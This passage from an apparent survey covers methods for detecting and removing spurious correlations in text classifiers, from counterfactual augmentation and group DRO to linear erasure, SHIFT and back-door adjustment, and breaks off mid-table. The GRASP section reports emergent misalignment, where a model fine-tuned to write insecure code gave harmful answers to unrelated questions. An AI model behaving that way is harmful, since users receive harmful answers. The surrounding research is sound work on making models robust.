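CausaLM's error was between 0.01 and 0.04 throughout. For all three concepts, its error was smaller than CONEXP's, with the largest difference at the strongest correlation and the smallest at the middle level. From the weakest correlation to the strongest, the differences were 0.027, 0.015 and 0.122 for gender; 0.034, 0.004 and 0.142 for race; and 0.375, 0.257 and 0.477 for adjectives. (The CONEXP estimate of 0.080 for race lies outside its printed confidence interval, so one of those numbers must be wrong.)

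This is not clear support for the claim, because CONEXP measures something different from the true effect. Suppose that removing adjectives raises the probability of a positive rating by 0.2 in half of the reviews and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. Counting both labels, the probabilities in each review shift by a total of 0.4. The true effect is the average of these totals, also 0.4, and CausaLM averages in the same way. CONEXP averages the predictions before comparing them, so opposite shifts cancel. This probably explains why its estimate for adjectives was 0.010 instead of 0.397 when there was almost no correlation with the label.

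The true effects also grow, because the classifier learns to use the concept as a shortcut. The same proportional error is then larger in absolute terms. CONEXP's error did not grow as a proportion of the true effect. For gender, it was 77% at the lowest correlation and 73% at the highest. For adjectives, it fell from 97% to 80%.

INLP is a better comparison because it also changes the representation and trains a new classifier, and its estimates average the changes in the same way. CausaLM's advantage over INLP for gender was 0.188, 0.196 and 0.196 at the three levels. For race, it fell from 0.545 to 0.292. Neither trend suggests that protecting a control concept becomes more valuable as the correlation grows. However, the control concept was race for gender and gender for race, while the correlation that increased was with mood, so CausaLM was not protecting the features most likely to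 be confused with gender.

Feder and colleagues' experiment with topics came closer to testing whether adding a control helps. They estimated how a topic typical of film reviews affects a sentiment classifier, first with one other topic as a control and then with two. The second control lowered the estimate from 0.207 to 0.190 when the topic's correlation with the label was weakest and from 0.260 to 0.247 at the middle level, but barely changed it at the strongest, from 0.605 to 0.607. Again, though, the researchers varied the topic's correlation with the label, not with the other topics. There is also no measured effect to check these estimates against.

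Even so, a simple comparison can mislead somebody choosing between classifiers. The true effect of gender nearly doubled between the middle and highest levels, from 0.113 to 0.210, while CONEXP's estimate fell from 0.076 to 0.057. A third baseline compares the classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept. For gender it gave 0.003, 0.014 and 0.003, and for adjectives it was lowest where the true effect was highest. By either measure, the classifier with the strongest gender shortcut would have looked safer than the one trained at the middle level, whereas CausaLM put the three gender classifiers in the right order.

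### Later tests

Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, built a larger set of mood sentences with two levels of correlation. In the biased version, 80% of the joyful sentences and 20% of the others were about women. Their method splits BERT's representation of a sentence into a gender part, which contains everything a linear classifier could use to detect gender, and a remainder. It keeps the remainder unchanged and uses it to predict what the gender part would be in a sentence about someone of the other gender.

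They then gave a mood classifier both this artificial representation and the representation of a sentence with the gender really changed:

| | Same predicted mood | True average effect | Estimated average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, no correlation | 82.7% | 0.159 | 0.013 |
| Gender, biased data | 71.8% | 0.225 | 0.280 |
| Race, no correlation | 82.9% | 0.161 | 0.020 |
| Race, biased data | 73.9% | 0.192 | 0.211 |

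The causal method's explanations of individual sentences became less accurate as the correlation grew, while its estimates of the average effect improved. The improvement may have little to do with confounding. With unbiased data, the classifier had no reason to rely on gender, and the method correctly estimated an effect near zero, but the real edits still changed the predictions, possibly because they also changed the person's name. Lemberger and Saillenfest did not run a non-causal method at both levels of correlation, so these results don't show how the causal method's advantage changes as confounding grows.

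*Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023) describes a test with photographs of cars and planes. A number p sets how often a car carries a small tag with the letter Z instead of U. As p rises, the U tag should become less important to the "car" label. The paper's new method reproduced this decline, but so did others, so the test doesn't favour one type of explanation. The test also uses a tag that the classifier can use, whereas Zhao and colleagues are concerned with features the model ignores.

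### The best argument for the claim

Goyal and colleagues give the example of training images in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles have a correlation of 0.8. Many explanation methods would then wrongly identify cars as a reason for detecting a bicycle. In their experiment with coloured bars, colour and orientation also had a correlation of 0.8, and TCAV wrongly rated colour as important.

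The example with acting and trailers shows why the problem should grow with the correlation r between the two topics. Suppose each topic appears in half of the reviews and the classifier's predictions depend only on whether acting appears. A concept model built on acting then recovers all of the predictions, while one built on trailers recovers (1 + r)/2 of them. The difference is (1 − r)/2, the share of reviews in which only one of the topics appears, and it shrinks as r grows.

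| r | Predictions recovered from trailers alone | Reviews out of 1,000 that separate the topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 350 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 250 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 | 100% | 0 |

With unlimited data and perfect training, a method that selects topics by agreement would still choose the acting topic for any r below 1. In practice, a concept model also has to optimise other things, such as coherence, and these can easily outweigh a difference of a few points in agreement. Intervening on the original classifier avoids this problem because the effect of removing each topic doesn't depend on r.

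This argument applies only if the intervention can change one topic without the other. HI-Concept has to learn its concept directions from the same reviews, and at r = 0.8 only 100 in 1,000 help distinguish the topics. Similarly, CausaLM can't hide one topic without damaging the other. The advantage of such methods might therefore grow at first, then shrink as the correlation becomes nearly perfect. Editing the text avoids this limit because an editor can produce the missing combinations.

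The table also suggests that the shape experiment should have tested higher correlations. Even at 0.5, the highest it used, a concept for the wrong shape would incorrectly indicate whether the right shape was present in a quarter of the images. ConceptSHAP may have had little trouble telling the two apart, which would fit its steady score. Zhao and colleagues could run a harder test at levels such as 0.8 and 0.95, using the same program with several seeds and counting the correct shapes.

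It is a reasonable hypothesis that causal concept discovery helps more as confounding grows, but so far it has only weak support from one experiment on images and mixed support from CausaLM's experiments on text. The evidence does justify distrusting a simple comparison of texts with and without a concept when that concept is strongly correlated with the label. There is no good evidence that pretraining increases the benefit of HI-Concept. A developer who chooses it for a large model for that reason may get worse results than with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, as Le Bail and colleagues did with Llama.

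## Removing the model's reliance on a spurious feature

After confirming a shortcut, a developer can change the training texts, the weight of each text in training, or the model's hidden representation. The best choice depends on whether the developer can name the feature and whether the training data include misaligned examples, in which the feature points to the wrong label.

### Changing the training texts

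If the feature is a single word, such as "trailer", a program can remove its correlation with the label through counterfactual data augmentation. The program copies every training review with its label, then deletes the word from the copy if it is there and adds it if it isn't. Each review then appears once with the word and once without, so the word carries no information about the label. This amounts to applying the intervention do(W) to the training set.

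A program can't insert a concept such as food so easily. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, used ChatGPT instead. They first had it label the concepts in each review, and found that Yelp reviews that mention food are mostly positive. To measure whether a classifier uses such a correlation, they compare its accuracy A on four groups of texts:

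bias = [A(positive, food) − A(positive, no food)] − [A(negative, food) − A(negative, no food)]

If the classifier treats food as a sign of a positive review, a mention of food raises its accuracy on positive reviews and lowers it on negative ones. Both changes increase the bias, but overall accuracy may change little. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a bias of 12 points for music in IMDb reviews. Yet its accuracy differed by less than 3 points between reviews that mentioned music and those that didn't, because the gain on one label largely offset the loss on the other.

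The researchers tried three repairs on eight concepts. Downsampling takes the reviews that mention the concept and deletes some with the more common label until the labels balance. For upsampling, ChatGPT adds a mention of the concept to reviews that have the rarer label and don't already mention it, without changing the sentiment. For example, it added a sentence about the limited choice at the cafe to a complaint about a zoo. Masking blanks out the ten words most strongly associated with the concept. The table gives DistilBERT's bias in points, and the average ignores the sign.

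| Training data | Average of eight concepts | Food (Yelp) | Music (IMDb) | Style (Amazon shoes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 3.4 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| Downsampled | 3.4 | −0.9 | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| Upsampled with ChatGPT | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 9.2 |
| Masked | 4.4 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 10.3 |

ChatGPT's additions worked best on average but were the least effective repair for food. Perhaps one added sentence about a cafe is too different from a review that is entirely about food. Masking helped little, since people can use far more than ten different words to mention a concept, and masking raised the bias for the colour of shoes from 1.4 to 5.9 points.

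Some of the remaining bias may come from how hard the texts are to classify, a weakness this measure shares with Serrano and colleagues' comparison. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 with balanced examples instead of fine-tuning it, and its bias was almost the same as DistilBERT's, at 3.0 points for food and 11.6 for style. Both models may also have learned the association in pretraining.

### Changing how much each example counts

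A developer who can't edit the texts can weight them differently in the average loss. In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) derive a weight for each example with label y and spurious feature s:

weight = n(y) / (K × n(y, s))

Here n(y) is the number of examples with label y, n(y, s) is the number of those that also have s, and K is the number of values that s can take. For "trailer", which is either present or absent, K is 2. In the example of 1,000 film reviews, the weights are:

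| | Reviews | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with "trailer" | 260 | 1.15 | 300 |
| Positive, without "trailer" | 340 | 0.88 | 300 |
| Negative, with "trailer" | 90 | 2.22 | 200 |
| Negative, without "trailer" | 310 | 0.65 | 200 |

The weighted share of positive reviews is now 60% with or without the word "trailer". But among films of the same kind, the word is now associated with negative reviews. For famous films, the positive share was 80% with or without the word before weighting, and is now 68% with it and 85% without it. For obscure films, the share was 40% either way, and is now 26% with the word and 48% without it. A model that recognises famous films by other words could therefore learn to treat "trailer" as a sign of a negative review.

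This happens because the weights cancel the overall correlation but do not remove its cause, the films' fame. Weighting the reviews separately for famous and obscure films, as in back-door adjustment, would avoid the problem but requires a record of each film's fame. Including a copy of every review with the word and one without it also avoids the problem, and does not require that record. ChatGPT's additions may have the same side effect as the weights, because they go mainly to reviews with the rarer label.

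Balancing the labels for one feature may skew them for others. Joshi and colleagues mention this problem when they summarise Schwartz and Stanovsky's case against balancing. Balancing a few confirmed shortcuts is probably safer than balancing the whole vocabulary.

### Group-based training and deep feature reweighting

Unlike fixed weights, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adapts to how well the model is doing on each group. It divides the examples by label and spurious feature, and minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss, with an adjustment for group size to limit overfitting.

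Deep feature reweighting (DFR) is cheaper because it leaves most of the model alone. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, starts from the observation that standard training learns the real features as well as the spurious ones, and mainly gives them the wrong weights. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the procedure, which comes to three steps:

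1. Train the whole model in the standard way.
2. Freeze everything below the last layer, and compute the hidden representation of each text in a small set with balanced groups.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from these representations, and use it as the new last layer.

Zhou and Zhu compare these methods with three that need no group labels. JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first misclassified. AFR also gives more weight to examples the first model does badly on, but retrains only the last layer. Zhou and Zhu's own method, CCR, combines reweighting with a causal score for each number in the hidden representation. The table shows BERT's accuracy on all examples and on the worst group. In MNLI the groups depend on whether a sentence pair contains a negation, and in CivilComments on whether a comment mentions a demographic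 group.

| Method | Group labels | CivilComments, all | CivilComments, worst group | MNLI, all | MNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 92.6% | 57.4% | 82.4% | 67.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.9% | 69.9% | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| DFR | Yes | 87.2% | 70.1% | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| JTT | No | 91.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| AFR | No | 89.8% | 68.7% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CCR | No | 90.0% | 70.7% | 80.7% | 75.2% |

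On CivilComments, all five methods raise worst-group accuracy by 11 to 13 points and lower overall accuracy by 1.5 to 5.4 points. Group labels make little difference there. They seem more useful on MNLI, where group DRO clearly does best. The smallest MNLI group, entailments with a negation, has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

CCR's causal score estimates how likely it is that a prediction is right with a feature and wrong without it. A shortcut would also score well on most training texts, because it helps to predict their labels, so the extra weight on misclassified examples has to offset this. The results on Yelp reviews in which the writing style predicts the rating are consistent with this explanation. The causal score alone raised worst-group accuracy from 85.0% to 85.8%. Adding it to the weights and a penalty that makes the features less correlated raised worst-group accuracy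 to 88.7%, compared with 87.0% without the score. Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Methods without group labels treat errors as signs of misaligned examples, so they also give extra weight to texts that the model misclassifies because they are difficult or mislabeled. DFR can fail because the last layer may no longer receive the information it needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important features before the last layer. They retrain on features selected from all the layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks. The same problem could occur with text. A new last layer would have trouble separating "movie" from "disappointing" in the RoBERTa model that Chew and colleagues trained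 on filtered reviews.

### Erasing a direction from the hidden representation

Linear erasure deletes a named feature from the hidden representation. The developer trains a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the feature from the representation z. If w is the vector of the probe's weights, the erased representation is

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w

This removes the part of z that lies in the direction w, so the same probe can no longer detect anything. A new probe might still find the feature in another direction. INLP therefore repeats the two steps many times, while LEACE calculates the erasure directly from a formula. To remove several directions at once, one can stack them as the rows of a matrix W and multiply z by

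P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

where I is the identity matrix.

The method depends on the probe using only the feature that the developer wants to remove. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that it often doesn't. In the earlier example, a sentiment classifier reads z, praise for the acting, and ignores e, mentions of trailers. Suppose both are coded as 1 or −1. Because the two features usually occur together, a probe for trailers might give acting half as much weight as trailers, so that w = (0.5, 1). After one erasure step, the acting feature becomes

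z′ = 0.8z − 0.4e

After the erasure, a review that praises the acting has a value of 0.4 if it mentions a trailer and 1.2 if it doesn't. Mentioning a trailer had no effect on the classifier before. With only two features, a second erasure step could delete whatever is left.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use the task feature, acting, even when the trailer feature alone allows perfect predictions. A probe that maximises the margin, the distance between its decision boundary and the nearest examples, will do so if the task feature separates those nearest examples correctly. The proof assumes that the representation is fixed and keeps the two kinds of feature apart.

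Their experiments don't make these assumptions. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect contradictions in MNLI, using only data in which the spurious feature, negation words, had a single value. The resulting classifier couldn't rely on negation, so removing the negation feature should have left it unchanged. Instead, INLP eventually reduced it to random guessing at every level of correlation between negation and contradiction except zero. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

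Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In an artificial task with a correlation of 80%, accuracy began to drop at the 27th step. By then, changing the spurious feature shifted the prediction by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained to make the probe fail, reduced the reliance on negation in MNLI but didn't eliminate it, and had no significant benefit on the tweets.

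A developer can respond by training the probe on texts in which the feature and the label are uncorrelated. On MNLI, the collapse didn't occur when the probe was trained this way. But a developer who has such texts can instead retrain the last layer on them, which is simpler and doesn't risk deleting the task feature.

### When the feature is necessary

Even accurate erasure can hurt performance if the task requires the erased feature. Joshi and colleagues tested this with two features of MNLI. The first was a pair of exclamation marks, which they added to the end of some hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. The second was lexical overlap, which the task requires. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on balanced data and applied INLP. Removing the exclamation marks hardly affected accuracy. Removing lexical overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the most affected group after about 300 steps, when the probe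 could no longer detect the feature well.

They attribute this to how such features combine with others. A model that handles "not good" correctly has to represent "not" as part of the phrase, so deleting "not" also deletes the phrase. Negation should therefore behave like overlap, although the removal experiment didn't include negation.

Balancing the data works better for necessary features, but it doesn't make the model equally good on all texts. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on high-overlap pairs with balanced labels, and it did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. An entailment with low overlap may require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, whereas one with high overlap may only require knowing that "whole" and "entire" mean the same. The same test with exclamation marks showed no large difference. For a necessary feature,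 a developer needs more examples of the unusual combinations as well as balanced labels.

### Why a feature can remain detectable after debiasing

Joshi and colleagues found that training a new probe to see whether it still finds the feature is a misleading way to check a repair. After the model was trained on balanced data, probes detected overlap with 91.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% after standard training. They still detected the exclamation marks 97.7% of the time, down from 100%.

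Compression, a finer measure, shows how efficiently a probe can encode the feature. It fell from 47.6 to 10.2 for the exclamation marks, so the model represented them less prominently once they were useless. For overlap, it stayed about the same (3.5 and 3.6), as expected if the model still needs the feature.

A probe can also guess a feature from its correlates. In the two-feature example, it could predict the trailers feature correctly in 90% of reviews from the acting feature alone. A probe accuracy of 90%, though well above chance, therefore doesn't prove whether the erasure worked.

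### CURE

Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, train a network to filter a concept out of the representation while protecting the rest. GPT-4o first labels the concept in each text, and a classifier learns to predict these labels from a pretrained model's representation x. The remaining steps are:

1. A content extractor f turns x into f(x). Its training loss is low when the concept classifier can only guess, and when a second network, r, can rebuild x from f(x):

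 L = L_concept + λ ‖ r(f(x)) − x ‖²

2. Another network, ψ, maps both x and f(x) to new vectors, and training pulls the two together:

 L_remove = max(0, 1 − cos(ψ(x), ψ(f(x))) − M)

3. The task classifier trains together with ψ and makes its predictions from ψ(x).

Here cos is the cosine similarity, and M sets how much of the concept may remain. A user can also reverse the loss to strengthen the shortcut if the model will only run on data with the same correlation.

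For RoBERTa on IMDb, accuracy on reviews with balanced concepts rose from 78.8% to 83.5%. On reviews with the same imbalance as the training data, it rose from 88.5% to 89.7%, so part of the gain may come from the additional layers. The balanced reviews also covered different concepts from the training data, so the test measures how well the classifier transfers to new topics. This is easier than a test in which the correlation reverses.

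Without the network r, which protects the rest of the representation, RoBERTa's accuracy on balanced Yelp reviews was 79.8%, compared with 91.5% for the full method and 89.3% with standard fine-tuning. But rebuilding x conflicts with removing the concept, because x includes the concept. If r could rebuild x perfectly, f(x) would still contain the concept in a form that the concept classifier can't read. CURE may therefore be hiding the concept from one classifier without removing it. Kocak and colleagues call the method unsupervised, but it depends on GPT-4o's labels, so it needs a concept that a language model can name.

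### SHIFT: removing features when no misaligned examples exist

Group-based methods can't work if the training data contain no misaligned examples. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) created this situation using Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced test set, its predictions matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was only 24.4%.

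Their method, SHIFT, works on the features that sparse autoencoders find in a language model's hidden representations. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss.
2. Have a person inspect the most influential features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the original data.

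The effect in the first step is an intervention on the model itself:

effect = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

where m is the loss on text x and a is the strength of the feature. Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimate the effects from gradients. In this experiment 67 features mattered, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote language associated with women.

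| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, without retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT performed almost as well as the classifier trained on balanced data, even though gender still perfectly predicted the label in its own training data. Removing individual neurons worked much less well, even using the balanced data, because single neurons usually respond to several unrelated things.

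Here a causal explanation led directly to a more robust model, but only because a person decided which features were legitimate and removed the others. Gender is also an unusually easy case, since most people would agree that it's irrelevant to someone's profession. The experiment used a model with 70 million parameters, and a larger one might have many more features to inspect. The method also requires sparse autoencoders for the model, which take a lot of compute to train, and it can't remove a shortcut that they fail to capture. The autoencoders in this experiment left 1% to 15% of the variation in the model's representations unexplained.

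### Blocking the shortcut during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, object to erasing features at all, because the pretrained model may need them. Their method, GRASP, tries to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on a feature, and doesn't require anyone to name it. It has three stages:

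1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a compact change ΔW to each weight matrix.
2. Find the strongest direction in each ΔW, given by its first pair of singular vectors, u and v.
3. Discard the changes and fine-tune again, removing that direction from every gradient g:

 g′ = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how far g points in the direction uvᵀ. This is the same projection as in linear erasure, applied to the updates instead of the representation.

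The second stage relies on the idea that a spurious feature shared by all the training examples changes the weights in the same direction each time, so its effects add up, whereas the effects of a varied task spread over many directions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the method finds the spurious direction more accurately as the task becomes more varied and the spurious feature dominates the updates more.

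The main test of GRASP used a model with 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write insecure code. Such training can also cause harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.0% of answers were harmful, excluding incoherent ones. GRASP lowered this to zero, while the share of completions with the intended security flaw fell only from 93.9% to 92.3%. In another test, a smaller model learned from financial advice on Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning documents. The probability of right-leaning answers on other political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 0.40 with GRASP.

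None of these tests involved a classifier, and GRASP's assumptions may not hold for one. A sentiment classifier has a simple task, so the strongest direction in its updates might represent sentiment itself, in which case GRASP would block the task. A rare shortcut, such as an actor's name in 0.3% of reviews, would probably not produce the strongest direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

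### Choosing a method

Counterfactual copies are the best first choice for an irrelevant word that a program can insert or delete. They need no group labels or access to the hidden representation, and they avoid the side effects of weighting. They are unsuitable for "not", because inserting or deleting it can change the correct label. For "not", it is better to collect examples in which the word appears without its usual label, or to give such examples more weight.

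If editing is impractical but the developer can mark a few hundred misaligned examples, DFR is a good next step because it takes little compute. If it isn't enough, the shortcut has probably changed the lower layers too, and the developer can retrain the whole model with group DRO. If nobody can name the feature, JTT or AFR may still help, as long as the training data contain some misaligned examples. If they contain none, the developer has to create some by editing or try SHIFT.

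Linear erasure is hard to recommend when the spurious feature is strongly correlated with the label, and that correlation is usually why people want to remove the feature. CURE is worth trying for a broad concept such as food, but its advantage over simpler retraining is uncertain because Kocak and colleagues didn't compare it with group-based methods.

The repair should also come during or after fine-tuning, because *Causal-Debias* (Zhou, Mao and colleagues, 2023) found that stereotypes removed from a pretrained model came back when the model was fine-tuned.

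### Checks after the repair

Five checks cover the failures described above:

1. Repeat the edits that revealed the shortcut, using new texts, and measure whether the predictions still change. For a necessary feature, use texts that share it but have different labels.
2. Measure accuracy on misaligned examples. Kumar and colleagues compare it with that of a clean classifier, trained on data in which the feature has a single value:

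 spuriousness score = | 1 − (accuracy of the repaired model / accuracy of the clean classifier) |

If the repaired model classifies 60% of these examples correctly and the clean one 80%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means they do equally well. The same method should also be applied to the clean classifier. If it makes that classifier less accurate or more sensitive to the feature, it is removing the wrong thing. Researchers should then search for shortcuts again, since a repair can strengthen others, as the reweighting by Serrano and colleagues did. They should also repeat the training with several random seeds and use separate texts for choosing settings and for the final test.

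The number of misaligned test examples limits how much these checks can show. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 points, so an improvement of five points could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 examples, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

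## Whether debiasing helps more as confounding grows

Most repairs slightly lower accuracy on ordinary texts, so a developer needs to know when the benefit outweighs this loss. Zhao and colleagues expect causal explanations to help more as confounding grows, and one might expect the same of debiasing. A stronger spurious correlation reduces accuracy more when it no longer holds, but it also leaves fewer examples from which a model could learn anything else.

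### Why the benefit might rise or fall

Suppose a spurious cue, such as an actor's name, agrees with the label in a share q of the training reviews and, among reviews with the same label, is unrelated to the rest of the text. The best classifier for such data multiplies the odds suggested by the rest of the text by q/(1 − q) in favour of the label the cue points to. At q = 0.9, this factor is 9, so when the cue points to the wrong label, the classifier makes a mistake unless the rest of the text favours the right label by more than 9 to 1. At q = 0.7, odds above about 2.3 to 1 are enough.

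The weights from the previous section would make the cue uninformative by giving the misaligned reviews as much total weight as the aligned ones. But when misaligned reviews are rare, each gets a large weight, and the result depends heavily on which few are in the sample. A standard formula, (Σw)²/Σw², converts a weighted sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted reviews, which here is 4q(1 − q) times the original number.

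| Cue agrees with label | Odds needed to overrule a misleading cue | Misaligned reviews in 1,000 | Equivalent number after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 300 | 840 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 100 | 360 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 | 40 |
| 100% | No odds are enough | 0 | – |

The benefit of debiasing might therefore rise and then fall as confounding grows. At 99%, a classifier trained the standard way relies on the cue almost completely, but the debiased classifier learns from the equivalent of only 40 reviews. At 100%, weighting can't help, because no training review has a misleading cue.

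Confounding can also grow in another sense, when new texts differ more from the training data. Let t be the share of test texts in which the cue points to the right label, and let A and M be a classifier's accuracy on aligned and misaligned texts. Its overall accuracy is tA + (1 − t)M. If debiasing changes the two accuracies to A′ and M′, then

gain = (1 − t)(M′ − M) − t(A − A′)

Debiasing usually raises M and lowers A, so the gain has to increase as t falls. An experimenter who trains one debiased and one standard classifier and tests both at five values of t will see a steady rise because of this arithmetic. To find out whether a stronger correlation in the training data makes debiasing more useful, the experimenter has to vary q and retrain.

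### Back-door adjustment

Back-door adjustment turns the formula from the "trailer" example into a classifier:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) p(z)

where x is the text and z is the confounder. Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, apply it to logistic regression in two steps:

1. During training, add features that tell the classifier the value of z for each text.
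2. For a new text, whose z is unknown, make one prediction for each possible value and average them according to how common each value was in training.

The added features let the classifier attribute differences between the groups to z, which reduces the benefit of putting weight on words that merely reveal z. A number v sets the size of these features. Training penalises the squares of the weights, and raising v from 1 to 10 lets a weight one tenth as large have the same effect with a hundredth of the penalty. A higher v therefore makes the classifier rely more on z and less on the words.

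In their main test, Landeiro and Culotta used tweets to classify 6,000 people as being in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. They varied the share of men who were in New York from 10% to 90%, separately for the training and test data. The correlation between gender and city therefore ranged from −0.8 to 0.8 in each, and differed by up to 1.6 between the two.

When there was no difference, the adjusted classifier with v = 10 scored at most about 2 points below the other methods. When the difference was between 0.6 and 1.6, it beat ordinary logistic regression by about 20 points, according to Landeiro and Culotta. With v = 1, the margin was only about 5 points, so most of the benefit depended on choosing a strong adjustment.

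A difference of 1.6 requires a strong correlation in training that fully reverses in the test. A difference of 0.8 could mean either that a strong training correlation disappeared in the test or that the training data had no correlation, so there was no bias to remove. The accuracy results therefore don't isolate the effect of training correlation.

Another result does isolate it. Landeiro and Culotta looked for words whose weight has one sign when the classifier trains on everybody and the opposite sign when it trains on men and women separately. This reversal is a case of Simpson's paradox, and such words mislead the classifier. As the training correlation approached its extremes, the share of these words rose quickly with ordinary logistic regression but stayed roughly constant with the adjustment at v = 10. The adjustment evidently has more errors to correct as confounding in the training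 data grows, although this result concerns weights, not accuracy.

In the film-review test, the confounder was whether the film was horror, and horror films had few positive reviews. Balancing the groups by discarding reviews left so little data that this method scored about ten points below the others. On Twitter, where the groups were already equal in size, the same method was among the best when differences were large.

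The hardest case used speeches from the Canadian parliament, where the classifier had to identify a speaker's party. In the older speeches every Liberal belonged to the governing party, and in the newer ones every Conservative did. The correlation between party and government was perfect in training and fully reversed in the test. With only five newer speakers added to the training data, a balanced subsample beat all the other methods, including back-door adjustment, by 5 to 15 points. Back-door adjustment performed best once there were 58 newer speakers. With fewer, the classifier had too little evidence about how Liberals speak in opposition.

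The method also depends on accurate records of the confounder. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) explains that if a developer has to predict the confounder, errors in the predictions make the usual adjustment ineffective. The paper corrects the predictions to match a separate estimate of how the confounder relates to the label. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) extends the method to several confounders and finds that adjusting for one of them lowers accuracy in some cases.

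### Clinical notes from two sources

*Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* (Ding, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) applies back-door adjustment to the hospital problem from the first section. The task is to detect signs of drug abuse in notes about chronic pain patients at one medical centre and intensive care patients at another. The source of a note is the confounder.

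The researchers measured confounding with the ratio α, the share of positive notes at the second source divided by the share at the first. In the main experiment, α was 0.33 in training and varied in the test. They measured performance as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every positive note above every negative one. They then fitted a line to performance against the logarithm of α. A slope of zero would mean that changing α had no effect on performance.

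When 20% of all notes were positive, the size of the slope was 0.016 for a classifier based on individual words, 0.035 for one using Sentence-BERT and 0.012 for one using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Adjustment reduced the size of the Sentence-BERT slope to 0.005. If the logarithm is natural, raising α from 0.33 to 3 would lower the Sentence-BERT classifier's performance by 0.08 without adjustment and by 0.01 with it.

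Adjustment made relatively little difference to Llama 2, which was already less sensitive to confounding. This runs against the idea that larger pretrained models suffer most from confounding and so gain most from causal methods. But Sentence-BERT was more sensitive than the simple word classifier, so pretraining doesn't have a consistent effect here. Ding and colleagues saw similar trends on hate speech from two sources. In both cases the language models only supplied representations for a logistic regression, so the results may not carry over to full fine-tuning.

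### Fine-tuning BERT when nobody has recorded the confounder

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, propose a method designed to work without a record of the confounder. It uses two copies of BERT, one frozen and one fine-tuned. A small network learns features that look the same in both copies, which are assumed to be more stable than features that appear only after fine-tuning. Another network summarises low-level information from BERT's first layer, where a planted cue is easy to detect.

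The method classifies a text by combining the text's stable features with the low-level summaries of other texts in the same batch. It repeats this 20 times with different summaries and averages the predictions to reduce the influence of the text's own low-level cues. Replacing the frozen copy with a second fine-tuned copy lowered the results to those of standard fine-tuning.

Yu and colleagues attached tags to "the" and "and" in Amazon and Yelp reviews, turning "the" into "thexxxx", for example. In another experiment, the tags named the website. The tag matched the expected label in 90% of the training texts, and in 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the test texts. The table shows the gain in F1 points over standard fine-tuning. It includes stochastic weight averaging, a general method that averages a network's weights from several points in training, without causal reasoning.

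| Tag is right in the test | Causal: Yelp | Causal: Amazon | Causal: website tags | Averaging: Yelp | Averaging: Amazon | Averaging: website tags |
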